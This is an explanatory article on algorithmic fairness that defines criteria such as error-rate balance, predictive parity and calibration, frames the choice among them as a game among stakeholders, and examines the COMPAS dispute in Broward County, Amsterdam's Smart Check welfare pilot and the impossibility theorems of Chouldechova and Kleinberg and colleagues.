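# Fairness in algorithmic decisions as a strategic interaction among stakeholders with incompatible criteria

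## The decision systems, the fairness criteria and the idea of a game

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer systems that sort people do so fairly. Courts use such systems to estimate which defendants will commit another crime, banks use them to estimate which borrowers will repay, and employers and welfare offices use similar ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, "fair" has its ordinary meaning here, which people already disagree about. Researchers have tried to make the idea testable by defining fairness criteria, which are conditions that a decision rule must meet to count as fair. A fairness metric measures how far a rule falls short of a criterion. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of Harvard lecture notes (de Raaij, 2026), reports dozens of proposals in the past decade and no agreement on the right one.

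Several popular fairness criteria cannot all hold at once except in unusual cases, so choosing a criterion also means choosing whose complaint goes unanswered. Some researchers have concluded that this choice is best understood as a game in the economists' sense.

### From data to a decision

A typical system starts from records of past cases. Each record contains features of a person, such as age, income or number of previous arrests, and a label, which is the outcome to predict. A learning program finds patterns that connect the features to the label and uses them to give each new person a score. The score may be a yes or no, or a number. COMPAS, a risk tool that many US courts use, scores defendants from 1 to 10.

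A decision system can be unfair because of the data used to build it. A parole board wants to predict who will commit a violent crime, but the available data record arrests instead. *Fairness in Prediction and Allocation* (Morgenstern and Roth, 2021) points out that if police stop Black people more often than white people who behave the same way, arrest data will make Black people look riskier than they are, and the program will reproduce the pattern. A model can also be unfair when its labels are correct. Suppose a college predicts talent from the number of advanced science courses an applicant has taken, and some applicants come from poor schools that offer none. A single model for all applicants will fit the larger group best. If most applicants come from rich schools, the model will underrate talented students whose schools didn't offer the courses.

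Deleting group membership from the data does not reliably make decisions fair. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan show that a program can work out who belongs to a group by combining many features that are each only slightly correlated with membership.

To get from a score to a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold. US lenders commonly offer their best rates to people with a FICO credit score of 620 or more, on a scale from 300 to 850; de Raaij gives the default rate at that score as 18%. Statistical theory offers some guidance on where to put the line. If a wrong flag and a missed case cost the same, the rule with the fewest expected errors flags everyone whose probability of the outcome is above one half. If the costs differ, the line moves. Flagging a person with probability *p* is worthwhile when *p* times the cost of a miss exceeds (1 − *p*)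 times the cost of a wrong flag, which works out as

*p* > cost of a wrong flag / (cost of a wrong flag + cost of a miss).

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that missing a reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly flagging a defendant. The first figure puts the risk threshold for flagging a defendant at about 0.28 and the second at about 0.06. These thresholds would lead to very different decisions, and data about defendants cannot determine which one a court should use.

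Some systems act on the flag directly. For example, a bank's software may turn down an application. Morgenstern and Roth observe that the prediction more often informs a person who also has other information. A judge who sees a high score may still release the defendant, which makes it hard to tell how much of the eventual harm or benefit came from the tool.

### The stakeholders

A stakeholder is any party with an interest in how the system works. The stakeholders in a risk tool used in court include the defendants, the judges who read the scores, the company that sells the tool, the lawmakers or regulators who permit it, and the public, whose members may be victims of a crime that the tool failed to predict. These parties want different things. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) lists institutional utility, individual well-being and regulatory oversight as conflicting goals, and criticises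 the usual technical method for optimising the decision-maker's goal and treating fairness as a constraint.

Stakeholders differ from the groups that the criteria compare, such as Black and white defendants. A defendant who will not reoffend and a neighbour who fears burglary may belong to the same group and want opposite things from the tool.

Somebody also has to decide who counts as a stakeholder. *FairPlay* (Behzad, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets several parties jointly adjust the data behind a hiring system. The five parties are a hiring agency, the employer, a manager, the coworkers and a union representative, but no job applicant. All five have an equal say, although the paper acknowledges that real stakeholders differ in power.

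### One rule and its counts

In a made-up example that illustrates the criteria, groups A and B have 1,000 defendants each. In A 500 will reoffend and in B 200 will, so the base rate, the share of a group that has the predicted outcome, is 50% in A and 20% in B. The example assumes that these labels are true. Under Rule 1, a tool correctly flags 80% of the reoffenders in each group as high risk. It also wrongly flags 20% of those who will not reoffend in A and 10% of those who will not reoffend in B.

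| Rule 1 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend, flagged (true positives) | 400 | 160 |
| Reoffend, not flagged (false negatives) | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend, flagged (false positives) | 100 | 80 |
| Do not reoffend, not flagged (true negatives) | 400 | 720 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 67% |
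| Share flagged | 50% | 24% |

"Positive" means only that the person has the outcome or that the tool predicts it, even if the outcome is bad, such as default in lending. Rule 1 makes 200 errors in A and 120 in B, a total of 320 among 2,000 people.

The false positive rate is the share of people *without* the outcome who are flagged. Under Rule 1, it is 20% in group A (100 of 500) and 10% in group B (80 of 800). The false negative rate is the share of people *with* the outcome who are not flagged, and it is 20% in both groups. **Error-rate balance**, also known as equalized odds, requires both rates to be equal across groups. Rule 1 equalizes the false negative rate but not the false positive rate, so a person in A who will not reoffend is twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as such a person in B.

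Published accounts calculate the false positive rate with different denominators, and the choice affects which group appears to be treated unfairly. The standard definition, Chouldechova's, divides false positives by the number of people who do not reoffend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides them by the number of people flagged, which for Rule 1 gives 20% in A and 33% in B, so B appears to be the group treated unfairly.

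Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who reoffend. It is 400 of 500 (80%) in A and 160 of 240 (about 67%) in B. **Predictive parity** requires this share to be equal across groups, so Rule 1 fails again. A judge who treats every flag as equally strong evidence will be too hard on flagged defendants in B or too easy on those in A. Morgenstern and Roth use a stricter version that also requires equal reoffending rates among the unflagged. Rule 1 fails this version too, because 20% of the unflagged people in A reoffend, against about 5% in B.

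**Demographic parity** requires only that the same share of each group is flagged, hired or given a loan. Rule 1 flags 50% of one group and 24% of the other, so it is far from meeting this criterion. Chouldechova sets demographic parity aside for reoffending, where it is hard to justify, but considers it well suited to hiring and admissions. A poor classifier can also satisfy it easily. In de Raaij's example, each group has two qualified and two unqualified people. The classifier selects the two qualified people in one group and the two unqualified people in the other. Demographic parity holds because the classifier selects half of each group.

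The last criterion, **calibration**, applies to the score behind the flag. A score is calibrated if, in every group, the share of people with a given score who have the outcome equals that score. For example, 60% of the people with a calibrated score of 0.6 reoffend, in both A and B. Chouldechova's definition is looser and requires only that this share be the same across groups at each score. The difference is small because relabelling the scores turns the looser property into the stricter one, as *Classification* proves.

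Calibration sounds like predictive parity, and people often treat the two as one. They can come apart, because two groups may have their scores in different places. Here is one set of scores, out of many possible ones, that would produce Rule 1 with a threshold of 0.5:

| Score | People in A | Of whom reoffend | People in B | Of whom reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 500 | 400 | 80 | 64 |
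| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 160 | 96 |
| 0.20 | 500 | 100 | 60 | 12 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 700 | 28 |

Every score is accurate in both groups, so this tool is perfectly calibrated. But a flag is right 80% of the time in A and only 67% of the time in B, because the flagged people in A all have a score of 0.80 and most of those in B have 0.60. Moving the threshold to 0.28 changes nothing, while moving it to 0.06, the threshold for a court that considers a miss fifteen times as bad as a wrong flag, makes the tool flag all 1,000 people in A and 300 in B.

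It is possible to repair one of Rule 1's failures, but not all of them, with an imperfect tool when the base rates differ.

### What makes something a game

Game theory studies situations in which the result of one party's action depends on what the others do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* opens with two hunters who have lost sight of each other. Each can keep hunting the deer, which takes two people to catch, or settle for a hare, which one person can catch alone. Both would rather have half a deer than a hare.

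The hunters are the *players*. A *strategy* is a player's full plan of what to do, here "deer" or "hare". A *payoff* is a number for how much a player values the result, say 2 for a share of the deer, 1 for a hare and 0 for going home with nothing. An *equilibrium* is a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. Both hunting deer is an equilibrium, since a hunter who switched to hare would drop from 2 to 1. Both hunting hare is also an equilibrium, since a hunter who switched to deer alone would drop from 1 to 0.

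So a game may have several equilibria, and the basic theory does not determine which one the players will reach. An equilibrium may also be worse for everyone than another outcome. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no available change would make one player better off without making another worse off. Two hunters catching a hare each is not Pareto-efficient, because both prefer the deer. Pareto efficiency is a weak standard, however, since an agreement that gives one hunter nearly the whole deer can meet it.

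Payoffs rank the results for one player. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that standard game theory does not compare satisfaction between players, so a payoff of 2 for each hunter does not mean that both are equally satisfied. This limit matters in disputes about fairness. Anyone who adds up the payoffs of a defendant, a judge and a software company, and calls the rule with the largest total the best one, is assuming that those payoffs can be compared, which standard game theory does not assume.

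The hunters so far cannot bind each other to an agreement. Cooperative game theory deals with players who can make binding agreements, for instance by contract. Suppose the hunters bargain beforehand over how to divide the deer, and each will hunt a hare if the talks fail. The hare is then their *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets without an agreement. Neither hunter will accept a deal worth less to him than the hare. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026), a paper on automated negotiation, calls an outcome "individually rational" if it leaves no participant below this level. A hunter with a good fallback can hold out for more of the deer.

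When talks about a decision system fail, the existing system presumably usually stays in place. According to *Bargaining Over Bias* (2026), designers almost always set fairness thresholds on their own. If so, the designer enters the negotiation with their preferred threshold already in place, and the other stakeholders have to offer something to change it at all.

### Three interactions under one name

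Writers on fairness use the language of games for at least three situations, and these have different players and different open questions.

One kind of game is a dispute among stakeholders about which criterion should apply. A defence lawyer presses for error-rate balance, a vendor for predictive parity, and each may exaggerate, concede or walk out. The defendants' behaviour is taken as fixed, so the 500 and the 200 stay the same while the parties argue over whom to flag. Behzad and colleagues have this kind of game in mind. *Bargaining Over Bias* also deals with it, treating the permitted disparity between groups as a term in a contract.

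A regulator may need a builder to comply with a criterion that is already settled. Suppose the law requires false positive rates within two percentage points of each other. The builder knows the data and the model, while the regulator may see only a report. The builder might retrain the system, or might look for test data on which the old one passes. The regulator usually moves first and has to anticipate this, so the outcome depends mostly on the order of moves and the difference in knowledge.

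The decision-maker also faces people who adapt to the rule. *Classification* notes that the standard mathematics assumes a prediction cannot influence the outcome, and that this assumption often fails. For example, a college predicts that a student will drop out and offers help, and the student stays. In Morgenstern and Roth's model, each person weighs the expected benefit of a crime against that of staying within the law, so a base rate is the sum of many individual choices, and the court's rule affects those choices. On this view, Rule 1 partly determines the 50% and 20% base rates in the example. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) adds that people respond to the size of the reward or penalty attached to a classification, so two courts that flag the same people but set different penalties create different incentives to obey the law.

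Negotiation over a criterion, the builder's compliance with it and the reactions of the people judged can overlap in practice, since the negotiating parties have reason to consider the other two. But evidence about one is not evidence about another. If five volunteers agree on a criterion for a hiring dataset after an hour of play, the result is evidence about negotiation, not about whether a lender would pass an honest audit or whether borrowers would change their habits.

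The proposal examined here mainly concerns the dispute among stakeholders. Under this proposal, if no rule can satisfy everyone, choosing one is a strategic problem, and game theory can give the choice some structure. An online tutorial, *algorithmic fairness game theory*, calls choosing among the criteria "itself a strategic problem" because the parties have competing interests and every fairness constraint moves errors from one group to another. Behzad and colleagues conclude that people can negotiate an acceptable result without first agreeing on a theory of fairness.

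This argument has a gap, because criteria can conflict without all being legitimate demands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Brian Hedden holds that calibration within groups is the only one of the statistical criteria that fairness requires. If he is right, the defence lawyer who insists on error-rate balance is mistaken about fairness, and a compromise with the lawyer would build part of that mistake into the system. A defender of bargaining can answer that courts and banks need some rule before philosophers settle the question, and that the parties will push for their interests with or without a model of the process. This is a reasonable defence of bargaining as a way to reach a decision, but the decision could still be unfair.

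## Disputes over deployed systems

### COMPAS in Broward County

The best-known dispute over fairness criteria began in May 2016, when the US news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation of the risk-scoring tool COMPAS. It opened with two arrests in Florida for thefts of about $80 each. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend, got a risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery, got a 3 after shoplifting tools. Two years later, Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for stealing from a warehouse. Two cases prove little about a tool that scores thousands of people, so the reporters also did a statistical analysis.

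ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to court and jail records up to April 2016. They counted anyone with a new arrest within two years as a reoffender, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. The comparison of errors covers 7,214 people.

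COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica treated every score from 5 upwards as a flag, which gives these counts for the two largest groups:

| Broward County, scores of 5 or more | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
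| **Total** | **3,696** | **2,454** |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among people with a new arrest, it had failed to flag 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants. Both gaps disadvantaged Black defendants, and ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased.

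Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied in a 37-page paper by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan (2016). The paper argued mainly that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, because a flag was about equally reliable for both groups. The table supports this argument, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants had a new arrest. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twenty. According to ProPublica, the company dismissed the wrong predictions as being of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". The reasoning is presumably that a judge doesn't know whether a flagged defendant will reoffend, and so can't apply a rate that holds only among people who won't.

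The two sides were describing the same counts. COMPAS flagged 2,174 Black defendants and was wrong about 37% of them, which makes 805 people. It flagged 854 white defendants and was wrong about 41% of them, which makes 349. So a flag was wrong slightly *less* often for Black defendants. But the tool flagged a much larger share of them, and the wrong flags fell on a smaller pool of people without a new arrest (49% of the group, against 61% of white defendants). In general,

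false positive rate = share flagged × (1 − positive predictive value) / (1 − base rate).

The false positive rate is 0.588 × 0.370 / 0.486, or 45%, for Black defendants and 0.348 × 0.409 / 0.606, or 23%, for white defendants. If the flags had been as reliable for white defendants as for Black ones, with the same number of flags, the white false positive rate would have fallen to 21% and the gap would have widened slightly. Researchers soon generalized this arithmetic into a theorem.

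Northpointe also argued that ProPublica had inflated the false positive rate by counting medium scores as flags. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* cites the company's own user guide, which treats both medium and high scores as a reason for agencies to take more interest in a defendant. ProPublica had also tried a stricter cut-off, counting only scores of 8 to 10 as flags, and found a false positive rate of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. It called this a starker disparity because the ratio between the two rates had risen from two to three. Northpointe could equally have pointed out that the difference between them had shrunk from 21 percentage points to 11.

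According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 text on the law and economics of AI, both parties were right. Their main figures were, but some of what ProPublica wrote was wrong. Its reply to Northpointe describes the 45% as the share of "higher risk" Black defendants who were misclassified. That share is actually 37%, compared with 41% for white defendants, so the error reverses which group looks worse off. ProPublica's technical response also compares likelihood ratios, which measure how much a flag raises the odds of a new arrest above the group's starting odds. The ratio is 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica inferred that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own counts show the opposite, because the Black defendants started from higher odds.

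ProPublica's data also had a fault. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed that the reporters had correctly dropped people without a new arrest if their scores dated from after 1 April 2014, since two years had not yet passed, but had kept people from the same months who did have a new arrest. This added 998 people and raised the overall two-year base rate from 36% to 45%. Removing them doesn't change the false positive rate, which counts only people without a new arrest, and barely changes the false negative rate. But if the false negative rate stays the same, the positive predictive value for all defendants together falls from 61% to about 52%. The correction therefore affects ProPublica's central figures less than the ones Northpointe relied on, although it presumably lowers the predictive value for both groups.

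Both sides used arrests as a proxy for crime. ProPublica counted new arrests, and Northpointe's own earlier research had defined reoffending as an arrest that led to a charge. A person who commits a burglary and is never caught is therefore counted as not having reoffended. As Morgenstern and Roth warn of arrest data in general, part of the difference between the 51% and 39% base rates may reflect policing, and these records can't show how large that part is. Error rates and predictive values depend on the same label, so switching from one criterion to the other doesn't avoid the problem.

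The parties had different stakes in the dispute. Northpointe was a for-profit company whose customers were courts and corrections agencies, and a finding of racial bias threatened its sales. ProPublica replied that the test might serve those customers well and still look very different to defendants. In Broward County, a flag could affect the size of a defendant's bond or whether they went home before trial. If the false positive rate for Black defendants had matched the rate for white defendants, the tool would have wrongly flagged about 421 Black defendants instead of 805. The 384 people who make up the difference had the most at stake, but they took no part in the exchange. ProPublica argued on their behalf, though it presumably also had an interest in a striking story.

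COMPAS remained in use after the dispute. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider its scores at sentencing if the scores come with warnings about the tool's limitations. Northpointe merged with other companies in 2017 to form equivant, which says COMPAS helps agencies decide on the placement, supervision and case management of offenders. The tool's accuracy still matters to users such as a county jail in New Mexico, for which Severson (2026) drafted a four-year retrospective check of its predictions in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*.

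### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019 and tried to settle the question of fairness before using it. The city had reason to be careful, because the Dutch national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud over six years, partly on the basis of an algorithm's risk profiles, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents a joint investigation of the project by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

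When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application looks suspicious enough to pass to an investigator. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and payments may be late during the investigation. According to the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check, an algorithm trained on about 3,400 past investigations, was meant to take over the first screening. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefits, but not their gender, nationality or age. The city hoped to conduct fewer investigations, have a larger share of them be justified, and save €2.4 million a year.

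The model predicted the label "investigation-worthy", which, like an arrest, depends on what officials decide. The city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results under four measures:

| Smart Check before correction | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
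|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, while Dutch applicants fared worse on the last, the complement of positive predictive value. The COMPAS dispute showed the same pattern, but here a single party had all the figures and had to choose among the measures.

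The city chose the second measure, the "false positive share", because investigations harm people who have done nothing wrong, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It rejected equal reliability of flags, the criterion Northpointe had relied on, because it thought this criterion gave too much weight to the efficiency of the predictions and too little to their effect on vulnerable groups.

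The false positive share resembles the false positive rate but protects some people less, because its denominator is everyone in the group, including those whose applications did need investigating. The figures in the table imply base rates of about 47% among the Dutch applicants and 60% among the others. If the city had reached its goal exactly, with a share of 14% in both groups, a Dutch applicant whose papers were in order would still have faced a 26% chance of being wrongly flagged, and a non-Dutch applicant in the same position a 35% chance.

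Amsterdam's data protection officer, the city's Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the plan when the city consulted them. The city also consulted the Participation Council, an advisory committee of 15 people that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. City employees first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and two more meetings followed. The members got the city to reduce the number of variables and remove age. But in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". They argued that an algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

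The council wanted no algorithm at all, rather than one that met a different fairness criterion, so no change to the false positive share could have satisfied it. The city's project manager, Paul de Koning, came to doubt that the council would have approved Smart Check in any form.

The city went ahead, and its analysts ran the first model in May 2022. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The team ran the same test on the human caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing such a system, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

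The team reweighted the training data to correct the model. Past cases that had deserved investigation counted for more if the applicant had a Western nationality and for less if not. The weights went the other way for cases that had not deserved investigation. The model therefore learned a weaker link between the characteristics of non-Western applicants and trouble with their applications. The correction worked in tests by the city's criterion, since the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal. However, Lighthouse found that the gap in the reliability of flags between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had grown substantially. The model had already wrongly flagged parents more often than other people, and this gap, which the city had not been checking, also grew.

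Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of something like this. He wrote to officials that correcting for migration background would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postal codes.

The live pilot ran in mid-2023 (April to July according to the national Algorithm Register, June to August according to Lighthouse). The model processed nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias reversed. Smart Check was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and about the same share of its flags were justified. Lighthouse attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had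 been flagging about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have fixed that, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may account for part of it in a pilot of this size. Lighthouse also had to rely on the city's totals because privacy law kept the individual records closed, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

De Koning's team wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that a pilot whose algorithm turned out to contain "enormous bias" would have been very hard to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised the decision to continue. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also describes mounting political pressure. The city estimates it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000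 for Deloitte. Its entry in the Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but still describes the model as treating most groups more equally than caseworkers do and choosing better whom to investigate.

### Who could choose and who could refuse

In ProPublica's account of Broward County, no public body chooses a fairness criterion. Northpointe designed the scores and the county decided to use them. Predictive parity became the argument for keeping the tool only after someone challenged it. ProPublica could embarrass the company but could not withdraw the scores. Institutions with more authority showed little urgency. In 2014 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, had asked the US Sentencing Commission to study whether risk scores introduced bias into the courts, and the commission had not done so. The Wisconsin court could have barred judges from using COMPAS at sentencing but only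 required warnings.

In Amsterdam, the officials building the model chose the criterion deliberately. Even the elected city council heard about the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, said the councillors were "being informed" and had no vote. The Participation Council could get a variable removed but had no veto. Groot Wassink had the power to stop the system and did so 20 months after the welfare clients had asked the city to stop it.

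When the Participation Council walked away from the talks in Amsterdam, the city went ahead with its pilot, so the council's disagreement point was the system it opposed. This gave it very little bargaining power. After the pilot ended, applicants went back to the caseworkers, who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that returning to the caseworkers was also a decision. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always maintained this. In the United States, COMPAS was already in use, and it stayed in use when no agreement was reached.

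Neither case offers strong evidence that the parties acted strategically. Northpointe defended the criterion that its product met, as a company protecting its sales would do, but a statistician with no financial stake in the company might have defended it just as firmly. The Participation Council's withdrawal was more likely a plain refusal than a way to put pressure on the city, since van der Vliet recalls that everyone on the council opposed the plan from the start. Evidence of strategy would have to show that a party chose its position because of how others would respond. An internal memo might show this, as might a change of criterion when the first one stopped being useful. The closest thing in either case is Groot Wassink's remark, made months after the decision, about the criticism that would have followed.

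These cases also cannot show how common such conflicts are, because reporters selected both, partly for the documents they could get. ProPublica chose Broward County in part because Florida has strong open-records laws, and Amsterdam handed over its files at once because it was confident that it had built a fair model. The two cases do establish that people affected by the same working system can make demands of it that cannot all be met. Many other systems may never be disputed. The city of Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. Nobody can argue about unequal error rates until someone has calculated them, so a count of the known disputes would probably be too low.

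## Proofs that the criteria conflict, and measurements of how much

COMPAS and Smart Check each looked unfair to one group by some measures and to the other group by another measure. Chouldechova proved in 2017 that nearly every imperfect tool has this problem when the groups have different base rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces related results to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s, when several proposed definitions of a fair test turned out to be incompatible.

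### An identity from four counts

Chouldechova's proof needs only the counts of right and wrong predictions in each group. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, so that *pN* people have the outcome and (1 − *p*)*N* do not. Write FNR for the false negative rate. The tool correctly flags everyone with the outcome except those it misses:

true positives = *pN* × (1 − FNR).

Write PPV for the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct. There are then (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. At a PPV of 80%, for example, there is one wrong flag for every four correct flags. So

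false positives = *pN* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome gives the false positive rate, FPR:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

This formula follows from counting alone, so it holds for any rule, including a judge's hunches. For Rule 1, it gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% in group A and 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 10% in group B, which matches the earlier table.

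Suppose that PPV and FNR are equal across groups. The last two factors are then the same for both groups, and only the first, the odds of the outcome, can differ. The odds are 1 in A (500 to 500) and 0.25 in B (200 to 800), so A's false positive rate must be four times B's. A more accurate tool would lower both rates, but A's would still be four times B's.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the tool is perfect. The identity shows that it also disappears if the tool never flags anyone wrongly, even if it misses 20% of the reoffenders in each group, because PPV is then 100% and FPR is zero in both groups, though real tools rarely avoid all false positives. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the first two cases as the only exceptions.

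Changing the shared threshold does not usually equalize the groups' error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example of a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. At any shared threshold, the tool wrongly flags a larger share of people without the outcome in the first group and misses a larger share of people with the outcome in the second. Separate thresholds for each group can equalize the error rates, but the tool then treats people with the same score differently.

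### Two ways to repair Rule 1

Rule 1 flags 80% of reoffenders in both groups. If the court keeps that detection rate, it can equalize either the false positive rate or the predictive value between the groups, but not both.

Rule 2 equalizes the error rates by raising B's false positive rate from 10% to 20%. Rule 3 equalizes the predictive values by raising A's false positive rate to 40%, which lowers A's predictive value to 67%.

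| | Rule 1: A | Rule 1: B | Rule 2: A | Rule 2: B | Rule 3: A | Rule 3: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 | 400 | 160 | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 80 | 100 | 160 | 200 | 80 |
| Missed | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 67% | 80% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
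| Share flagged | 50% | 24% | 50% | 32% | 60% | 24% |

Rule 1 makes 320 errors in total, Rule 2 makes 400 and Rule 3 makes 420. Neither repair catches any additional reoffenders. Rule 2 adds 80 wrong flags in B and leaves the number in A unchanged. Rule 3 adds 100 wrong flags in A and makes flags in B no more reliable.

The court could get these results by replacing the existing tool with a lottery for some defendants. For Rule 2, the court picks one in seven defendants in B at random and flags 80% of them by lottery. This flags 80% of the reoffenders among them, as the tool would, but also 80% of those who would not reoffend. B's false positive rate becomes 6/7 × 10% + 1/7 × 80% = 20%. For Rule 3, the lottery covers one in three defendants in A, and the false positive rate there becomes 2/3 × 20% + 1/3 × 80% = 40%.

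With the scores assumed earlier, no rule can equalize the error rates with fewer than 400 errors. The tool separates reoffenders from others less well in A than in B, so the two groups can share only error rates that are achievable in A. Flagging nobody in either group gives 700 errors, applying A's present error rates to both groups gives 400, and flagging everyone gives 1,300. Lotteries between these options give totals in between.

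Predictive parity produces fewer errors if the detection rate can change. If the court keeps Rule 1 in A and flags only the 80 people in B with a score of 0.80, a flag is right 80% of the time in both groups, and the total is 352 errors. But the court now misses 68% of the reoffenders in B. Fixing detection at 80% makes the three rules easy to compare, but it rules out this option and accounts for most of Rule 3's extra errors.

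Errors of the same kind can also differ in how much harm they cause. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty and all others the minimum. Among people who will not reoffend, the groups' average penalties then differ by the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the two penalties. If a flag adds ten months in jail, people who will not reoffend serve on average four extra months in group A and one in group B under Rule 3, and two in both groups under Rule 2.

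### The theorem about scores

Error rates depend on where someone puts the threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a separate result about the scores themselves. In their model, a procedure sees each person's features and knows what share of people with those features have the outcome. It sorts people into bins, using a lottery if necessary, and gives each bin a score to serve as a probability. They state three conditions:

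- *Calibration within groups.* Each bin's score is accurate in both groups, in the strict sense defined earlier.
- *Balance for the negative class.* People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the positive class.* People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that scores can meet all three conditions only if the features allow perfect prediction (everyone's probability of the outcome is 0 or 1) or the two groups have equal base rates. Demographic parity is not one of the conditions.

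The proof begins with the total score in a group. Under calibration, a bin of 100 people with a score of 0.6 contains 60 people with the outcome, and the scores in it also add up to 60. Adding up the bins, the scores of the whole group sum to the number of people in it who have the outcome. Let *x* be the average score of people without the outcome and *y* the average score of people with it. Dividing by the size of the group gives

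(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*).

The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. The equation for group A is *x* = 1 − *y*, and for group B it is *x* = 0.25 × (1 − *y*). These lines meet only where *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the lines would coincide, and any point on them would satisfy both equations.

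For example, the calibrated scores behind Rule 1 average 0.68 for reoffenders in A and 0.56 for reoffenders in B. For people who will not reoffend, they average 0.32 in A and 0.11 in B. Each group's pair of averages lies on that group's line, but both balance conditions fail because the averages differ between the groups.

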